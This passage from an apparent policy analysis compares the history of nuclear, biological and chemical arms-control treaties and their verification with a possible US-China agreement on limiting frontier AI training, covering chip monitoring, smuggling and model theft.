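| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other intelligence | Expired in 1977 |
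| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, later 2,250 | Satellites and other intelligence | Never ratified, but broadly observed until 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | On-site inspections and data exchanges | Expired in 2009 |
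| START II, 1993 | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads | On-site inspections and data exchanges | Never took effect |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | No inspections of its own | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year, and data exchanges | Expired in 2026 |

The 1972 agreements limited things too big to hide, such as missile silos, submarines and radars, and barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. They didn't limit warheads, which satellites can't count inside a missile. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, and the number of warheads rose steeply while the freeze on launchers held.

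On-site inspections began with the INF Treaty, when Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and their counterparts did the same in Utah. Under New START, the two governments sent each other an average of five or six notifications a day about the movement and status of their forces, according to the Russian International Affairs Council.

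NIPP's complaint that Moscow cheated has some basis. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty forbade one. Moscow denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then took the radar down. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, and later left the treaty over the missile. But the Americans found both violations themselves, and neither gave Moscow anything close to a decisive advantage.

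New START's central limits held up better. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 because of American support for Ukraine, and stopped sharing data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department still found no large-scale activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024.

The treaties' effect on the danger is harder to judge. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000, but most of the decline followed the end of the Cold War, and the two countries sometimes cut faster than the START treaties required. Better relations probably did more than the treaties. But the treaties made the cuts predictable, so neither side had to plan for the worst.

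### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The previous September, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally answered, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

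No treaty cap on strategic weapons was legally in force between 1977, when the SALT I freeze expired, and 1994, when START I took effect, so the Federation of American Scientists isn't quite right to call the present the first time since 1972 without one. For most of those 17 years, Washington and Moscow kept roughly to the SALT limits through parallel promises. Russia's present promise could therefore last for some years. It could also fail quickly, since the Federation estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side fully loaded its missiles and bombers.

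Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. On 19 November he, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they gave no timetable, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect formal talks, two-way or three-way.

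China has more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has long said that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Xi left that demand out of his statement before the summit, which may or may not be significant. Trump said that morning that the Chinese ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

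Washington signed its nuclear arms limits with Moscow, but an AI agreement needs Beijing and doesn't need Moscow. This greatly weakens the comparison, because Washington and Beijing have never agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals. They held one round of nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

During the Cold War, the superpowers tried to keep arms control separate from their other disputes, though the Senate refused to ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Federation of American Scientists doubts this is still possible, since Russia and China now both tie nuclear talks to their overall relationship with the United States. An AI agreement would be at least as exposed to other disputes, because one of them is over Taiwan, where most AI chips are made.

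### What else an inspector learns

The quarrel over three inspections or seven is an example of a general problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weak points that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal is possible only if each side can safely give as much access as the other needs to be reassured. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

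Soviet leaders had real secrets to protect. In 1960 Khrushchev was boasting about his long-range missiles when he had only a handful, which foreigners travelling around the country might have discovered. Inspections have also served as cover for spying. In Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence used the United Nations' weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Negotiators have sometimes eased the conflict between verification and secrecy by controlling what inspectors see. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could first cover them to hide their design. Inspectors could also use radiation detectors to check the host's claim that an object was non-nuclear. They needed to know the number of warheads, which was fairly easy to check without revealing the secret design.

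Inspectors under the arms treaties mostly counted launchers, and an AI treaty could have them monitor chips without inspecting models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs is right that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor", but this doesn't show, as it argues, that nothing similar to the arms treaties will work for AI. Monitoring chips could still be intrusive. In a data centre that ordinary customers share with an intelligence agency, a monitor looking for a forbidden training run may have to learn something about all the other work done there.

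### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that these old problems make each other worse in AI. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. This would give each side warning of what the other was doing, without capping anything.

A government that fears for its secrets will restrict the data it shares, which leaves the other government less sure that the first is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the second country then use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which renews the first government's fear for its secrets.

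Better technology doesn't necessarily make a deal easier. Suppose, on an invented scale, that monitors need 40 units of data to detect a forbidden run and the host can safely give up to 45, so a deal is possible. Then AI tools improve, and monitors need only 30 units. But the same tools can work out more secrets from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The host can now safely give only 25 units, which is too little for a deal. A host must also consider what future systems could extract from data its rival has stored.

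Daley's discussion of domestic opponents draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country could muffle the shock of a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large enough underground cavity, but it would have to find suitable rock, dig an enormous hole in secret and contain the debris. Opponents of a full test ban assumed that a cheater would manage all of this, and supporters assumed that it wouldn't. Critics of an AI limit will find many similar ways to cheat, such as splitting a training run between many small sites.

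Still, the nuclear record suggests that the loop creates pressure without making the outcome certain. The American demand fell from 20 inspections to seven partly because better seismology had left fewer Soviet earthquakes that looked suspicious. Later, a new leader in Moscow accepted inspections that his predecessors had refused for decades. Daley himself thinks governments can slow the loop but not break it.

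His main proposal, which he calls filterability, is that the monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else and let the inspected country check what the system collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. He also wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but the work took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

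In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would record the whole training run, and inspectors would later repeat small parts of the run and check that the results matched the fingerprints. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing on its own, so the model could stay secret.

Sampling also works better for AI training than it did for earthquakes, because a large training run has to use many chips at once, whereas a hidden nuclear test was a single event among many shocks. If someone secretly used 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a data centre, those chips would need about 29 days to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors who examined the logs of 300 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. This assumes that the logs haven't been falsified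 and that the inspectors know about the data centre.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of checking large-scale AI development would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. This preparation would include building secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and starting a partial system early so that governments can extend it quickly once they want to. In 2025, Baker and several colleagues described six largely independent verification methods, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower protection, and noted that much of the technology still had to be built or tested against serious attack. Their work suggests that verification is an engineering task that could succeed, but no two rival countries have tried it yet.

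### Limits came after Hiroshima

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that governments limited nuclear weapons only after everyone had seen what they could do. The test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The first limits on missiles came 27 years after Hiroshima, and the first treaty to abolish a whole class of them came 42 years after. An agreement on frontier AI is meant to prevent something that doesn't exist yet and whose danger experts still dispute.

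The dates are right, but governments have sometimes banned weapons in advance. The ABM Treaty prohibited missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space, most of which nobody had built. In 1967 the superpowers and many other countries agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which no country had yet done. These examples are the best replies to the objection, but they are limited because everyone already understood nuclear explosions and neither side was giving up something it badly wanted.

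The superpowers had less success limiting a new technology that one of them wanted. In 1968 the United States began testing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. When the SALT talks opened the next year, the Soviets had nothing comparable. The Americans proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which Moscow was sure to refuse, and the Soviets proposed one that allowed testing, which would have let them catch up. The resulting agreement, SALT I, did not restrict multiple warheads.

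The Soviets tested their own missiles with independently targeted warheads in 1973, about five years after the Americans, and their larger missiles could carry more warheads. By the end of the decade many Americans feared a surprise attack on their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had run the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what such weapons would lead to. This case is a closer match to frontier AI than the treaties optimists usually cite, because the leading country had to decide whether to give up a promising technology before its rival had it.

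### Only between equals?

Faran Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that past arms control worked because it regulated power between equals. He writes that every strategic agreement came either at overall parity or after the weaker side decided it couldn't win and should settle. He finds no case in which two unequal states made a deal that took away the leader's overall advantage or held back the other's development.

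The test ban doesn't fit the first part of this. In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, but the ban let both keep developing weapons through underground tests, so the leader gave up little. Later treaties were often unequal on paper. SALT I froze the United States at 1,710 missile launchers and the Soviet Union at about 2,360, while the Americans had more warheads and bombers. Under the INF Treaty the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. In each case the two sides were roughly balanced overall, as Mahmood says. The 1922 naval treaty is a better counterexample. The United States could have outbuilt every other navy, but it accepted equality with Britain in battleships, and Japan accepted three-fifths of either country's total.

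Mahmood's exception for a weaker side that gives up hope is also broad. He reports that American policymakers want to stretch their lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating, so that Beijing prefers a deal now to a worse one later. Goldstein and Salib's plan depends on similar pressure. The INF Treaty gives this some support. The Soviets had deployed new missiles aimed at Europe, and talks went nowhere until NATO deployed its own in 1983. The Soviets first responded by walking out, and the treaty came only after Gorbachev had taken power. China, facing much larger nuclear arsenals, has so far refused to negotiate and built more warheads.

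Neither side could win, which probably mattered more than equality between them. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other even after being attacked first, so another thousand warheads added very little. In the earlier game of racing and restraint, this corresponds to a small gain from getting ahead. Daley notes that AI may not give countries the same reason for restraint, since a leading country that expected lasting dominance would have little reason to accept even monitoring.

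The risk of losing control of AI could give both countries a shared interest as real as the fear of nuclear retaliation. But leaders in 2026 would have to accept partly on trust that the danger exists, whereas Soviet and American leaders could count the missiles aimed at them.

### Weapons and products

Governments owned every warhead that the treaties covered, and no company lost customers when missiles were scrapped. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) stresses that private companies lead AI development and that the American government has less control over them than it had over its own weapons. A limit on frontier AI would also hold back a technology that people use for medicine, research and ordinary work.

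The nuclear record has little that compares with this. The test ban covered "any other nuclear explosion", as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes. It therefore hampered an American plan to dig canals and harbours with nuclear bombs, but that plan never had a significant market.

Washington can evidently stop a commercial AI product when it wants to. In June 2026, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Some companies may not mind a joint limit. Mahmood cites a leaked filing showing that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, and suspects that the voluntary safety accord signed at the White House in September gives loss-making laboratories an excuse to spend less. If he is right, the companies' interests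 are less opposed to restraint than the objection assumes, at least while racing costs them more than it earns.

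## The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals only after building them. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it made a more ambitious proposal to put the whole technology under international control, but the talks failed. The more modest Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being, while the other members agreed not to acquire any. Nearly every country has joined.

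People who want an AI treaty appeal to both the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the American proposal of 1946. The writer Sebastian Mallaby has called in Foreign Affairs for an AI equivalent of the NPT, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece that rejects the idea. Both attempts dealt with the same technology and the same two rivals, so comparing them helps to show what changed in the 22 years between them.

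### An authority that would own the mines

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Its scientific consultants, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not control atomic energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 instead proposed a United Nations body that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Countries could still run power stations on fuel that this body had treated to make it useless for weapons, a treatment the scientists wrongly thought was possible.

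The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, and the report set no date for it to stop making bombs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as his representative on the UN's new atomic energy commission, presented a revised version on 14 June. He told the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The original report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added swift penalties for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also left most mining to private companies. Under his plan,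 the first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would stay, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

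### Too many reasons to fail

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argued in 2025 that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), they conclude that rivals won't see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

The order of the steps supports this reading. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. If the United States had then walked away, it would have kept its bombs and had a good idea of which Soviet sites to target. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, since the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could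 be sure that the Soviets weren't building bombs.

A fairer timetable would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, believed he could catch up, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project.

The US government wasn't much keener on an agreement. By mid-1946, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of reaching one and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials saw no urgency because they expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the high-grade uranium and the industry to build a bomb soon.

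Secrecy also made agreement harder, through the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe. The Soviets feared that inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would expose their facilities to attack. The United States wanted to hide how few bombs it had, since even at the end of 1947 it had only 13.

American domestic politics also contributed. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives liked him, and soon regretted it. Baruch then made the veto his main issue, although critics including Acheson pointed out that the veto hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council did. Many of the scientists who might have improved the plan were busy fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme.

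Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Suppose there were four independent obstacles, each with a 70% chance of making the talks fail. The plan's chance of success would then have been 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. Removing one obstacle, the unfair timetable, would have raised it only to 2.7%. With numbers like these, we can learn very little from the failure about how much the unfairness mattered. Boudreaux's lesson is plausible, but it needs support from other cases.

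The same reasoning limits what pessimists can conclude from 1946. If only one of the four obstacles remained, the chance of success would be 30%. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know much more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and that their interests are less directly opposed. They also warn that this is a single case in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They mention a historian who speculated that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

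### The bargain of 1968

In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would own no mines. It opened in 1957 with a mandate to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries weren't diverting it to weapons. The historian Röhrlich stresses in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones.

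The NPT made those checks a general duty. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return, these countries get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though without a deadline or numerical targets. The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). France and China joined only in 1992.

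The NPT required very little of the two strongest countries. They had to avoid giving their nuclear weapons to other countries, which both wanted to do anyway. In August 1967, the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva submitted identical drafts of the treaty. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

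An agreement to limit frontier AI would require much more of the United States and China than the NPT required of the nuclear powers, because the two countries would be restricting themselves. The NPT is therefore poor evidence about whether they would sign. It is better evidence about whether they could get other countries to join once they had agreed with each other.

### What the inspectors count

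Safeguards work rather like an audit. A government declares all its nuclear material and the design of every facility that holds any, then reports what comes in, what goes out and what remains. Inspectors check these accounts by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved anything.

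If a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If inspectors find 102 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is roughly what the IAEA thinks a country would need for a first bomb.

Large plants are harder to audit. A plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. At such plants the agency has to rely heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors who are there almost all the time.

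The IAEA bases its goal for how quickly to detect a loss of nuclear material on how soon a country could turn that material into a bomb. The goal is about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and a year for the low-enriched uranium that power stations use. AI chips would need an even shorter interval, since a developer can switch them from permitted work to a forbidden training run almost immediately.

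Iraq exposed the main weakness of this system. It had joined the NPT and declared its nuclear material, and inspectors who visited its main research centre twice a year found all the declared material accounted for. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at the same research centre, in buildings they had never had the right to enter. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

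Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating, but other countries failed to stop it from building a bomb. In 1992 laboratory samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused further access, froze its reactors in a 1994 deal with the United States, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In the earlier model of cheating and punishment, a government responds once it discovers a violation. In this case the available responses were a war that could have destroyed Seoul or sanctions that North Korea was prepared to endure.

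### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

While running for president in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Nine have them today. Supporters of the NPT often make this comparison, and BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of excerpts for students, includes it.

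Citing Kennedy's forecast for the end of 1964 as evidence that the NPT worked gives the treaty too much credit. Only five countries had the bomb by then, so the forecast had failed well before anyone signed the treaty. His 1963 statement about 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s is a fairer test because the treaty was in force for most of that decade. But Kennedy was a politician arguing for arms control, so his fears are weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty.

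The Free Beacon, a critic of the treaty, says that four more countries have acquired the bomb since its ratification, but one of them, Israel, probably had the bomb before the treaty took effect in 1970, though it has never confirmed its arsenal. The other three are India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built bombs after 1970 and later dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

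India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and South Africa joined only after scrapping its bombs. This makes the record of countries that joined and stayed look almost perfect, which could be misleading. Suppose 50 countries can build bombs and only five want to. If those five stay out and the other 45 join, no member will build a bomb, even if the treaty has no effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how willing each country already was to join nuclear agreements. They still found that members were less likely to seek the bomb.

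The Free Beacon argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because most allies did not build a bomb when they trusted the United States to defend them. South Korea, for example, had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s and ended it under heavy American pressure, including threats to the alliance. Most South Koreans now want their own bomb, as doubts about American protection grow. Cost mattered too. Sweden, which had no alliance, gave up its programme in the 1960s partly because bombs would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces.

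Alliances can't be the whole explanation, since Switzerland and Egypt also considered a bomb and decided against it without an American guarantee. The treaty gave such countries some assurance about their neighbours, and it gave the great powers a legal reason to pressure countries that broke it. It probably made a real but minor contribution. The Quincy Institute distinguishes the treaty's rules and incentives from the great powers' efforts to stop particular countries, and argues that cooperation among the great powers has fallen apart in recent years.

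The treaty's 2026 review conference shows some of that strain. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. The main dispute was over a sentence saying Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the Americans insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Despite their quarrels, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to their resistance as well as the Iran war.

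This was a failure to agree on a text, and the treaty's obligations remain in force. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage. Other governments can see that Iran, a treaty member without a bomb, was attacked, while North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been invaded. An AI agreement would have the same problem if countries that accepted limits ended up more vulnerable than those that refused.

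### Uranium and chips

The NPT depends on the fact that nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Many proposals for AI give advanced chips the same role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and eventually security features in the chips themselves.

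The production of AI chips is more concentrated than that of sensitive nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, likewise thinks that nuclear-style rules would suit AI that poses serious risks, needs large resources and depends on physical equipment that others can monitor.

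Horowitz and Kahn disagree in their 2025 AI Frontiers essay, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input, given chip smuggling, China's own chipmaking and better algorithms.

Uranium was never as easy to control as this comparison implies. The United States secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore in the 1940s, and Groves counted on scarcity to hold the Soviets back. The Soviets found enough ore anyway and tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. The difficulty of enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, an industrial bottleneck like chipmaking, is what has slowed later countries. Groves's mistake is a reason to be cautious about expecting export controls to keep China behind for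 a decade.

The nuclear regime has also had smugglers. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. But the quantities involved with chips are much larger. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. How much such leaks matter depends on the limit:

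| Limit on a training run | H100 chips needed to reach it in three months |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues | About 320 |
| 10^26 FLOP, a common threshold for reporting when Belfield wrote | About 32,000 |

A few hundred chips would fit in a small lorry, and they give off no radiation for a border guard to detect. Running 32,000 of them takes roughly 45 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding large clusters than chips in transit. China's government has no reason to help enforce American export controls, but it would have some reason to stop smuggling by others if it had signed a treaty.

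Chips lose their value faster than bomb material does. Plutonium made in 1970 still works, but chips made in 2020 already compete poorly with new ones, so a country that loses its chip supply falls behind within a few years. Better algorithms partly make up for this.

The biggest difference is that people can copy a trained model. In the 1940s the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets American bomb secrets, but they still had to build reactors and factories to use them. Someone who steals a model gets the finished product. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

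Chip controls therefore can't do everything for AI that uranium controls did for bombs. They can slow the training of more powerful models, but they can't contain a model once it has leaked or its developer has published it. This is less of a problem for an agreement that stops everyone from training dangerous models than for one modeled on the NPT, which would let a few approved countries train them and try to keep everyone else from getting copies.

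Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This helps a treaty, because a violation that gives a country slightly better AI is less alarming than one that gives it a first bomb. But it also leaves no obvious place to draw the line. Röhrlich answers that nuclear technology didn't come with a clear line either. Most nuclear crises have been quarrels about where peaceful use ends, and governments had to negotiate the answer.

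Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set technical standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That may well be the better model for most uses of AI. It doesn't help much with the target agreement, because airlines and governments all want planes to land safely, while an AI limit would require rivals to give up an advantage. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that export controls can gain time, and that may be enough for a temporary limit on large training runs.

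Supporters of the nuclear model admit some of its weaknesses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the IAEA one of the clearest precedents for advanced AI. But Belfield acknowledges that the institutions he proposes could take "years or decades" to build, and that the case for them would be much weaker if developers could make frontier models with far less computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the nuclear regime still has significant gaps.

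### 1946 or 1968?

If AI today resembles nuclear technology in 1946, a limit on the United States and China is unlikely for now. If it resembles nuclear technology in 1968, the two countries might soon find they share an interest in restraint.

| | 1946 | 1968 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the rivals | American monopoly | Each could destroy the other | American lead of about seven months |
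| What they would give up | America its bombs, the Soviet Union its programme and secrecy | Very little | America its lead, China its chance to catch up |
| Evidence of the danger | Two ruined cities | The same, and the Cuban missile crisis | Expert warnings and some alarming incidents |
| Concern about other countries | Secondary | Shared and strong | Weak, at least in Beijing |

On most rows, 2026 looks closer to 1946, and the evidence of danger is weaker than it was then. But China is close behind the United States in AI, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946. The mid-1950s may be the closest match. The United States then had about ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, both sides were racing, and neither was yet sure that a war would destroy it no matter what it did. Talks on general disarmament failed in those years, but governments did create the IAEA.

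The best evidence of a move towards the conditions of 1968 would be that neither the United States nor China expected to win an AI race. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have argued that each could sabotage the other's most advanced AI projects, creating a standoff they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If both governments believed this, a race would offer them much less. Neither has publicly said that it does, and Washington's efforts to extend its lead suggest that it doesn't. It would also be evidence if the American lead grew to two years without giving the United States any real power over China, because that would show that being ahead isn't decisive. Zaidi and Dafoe see no sign yet of a point beyond which better AI stops being strategically useful, as extra warheads eventually did.

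In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both worried that West Germany and a growing list of other countries would get nuclear weapons. The Chinese government seems much less worried about who else has powerful AI, since it lets Chinese companies publish leading open-weight models. The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be much more convincing if China began to restrict these models, or if the United States and China proposed a common rule on selling advanced chips to third countries.

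Such a rule could also lead to limits on the countries that make it. On the day the NPT opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the Soviet Union had agreed to talks on limiting the superpowers' own missiles, and the first limits followed four years later. If the United States and China agreed on a rule for other countries, that would be a better sign that they might limit themselves than if they set up another warning channel.

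## Biological weapons, chemical weapons and a survey of 24 weapon technologies

Nuclear inspectors can track a few rare materials, but biological and chemical weapons come from microbes and compounds that hospitals, laboratories and factories handle every day. In that respect, these weapons are closer to AI. Governments have banned both kinds completely, but only the chemical ban has inspectors. Comparing the two bans is one of the few ways to see what inspections add to a treaty.

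### A ban without inspectors

After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It didn't stop countries from making and storing these weapons, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972, went much further. Its members may not develop, produce or keep biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined. But it did not set up an inspectorate. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

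Negotiators deliberately left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe report in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that Moscow would have found them unacceptably intrusive. Washington didn't press for them. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and his officials saw little military use for the weapons, so they assumed the Soviets would have little reason to cheat.

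The Soviet government saw more use in biological weapons. Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories whose stated purpose was to develop medicines and vaccines. The secret programme, which also included the army's own sites, eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on weapons made from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

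In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak within a year but couldn't prove it. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it. Matthew Meselson and colleagues then showed in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

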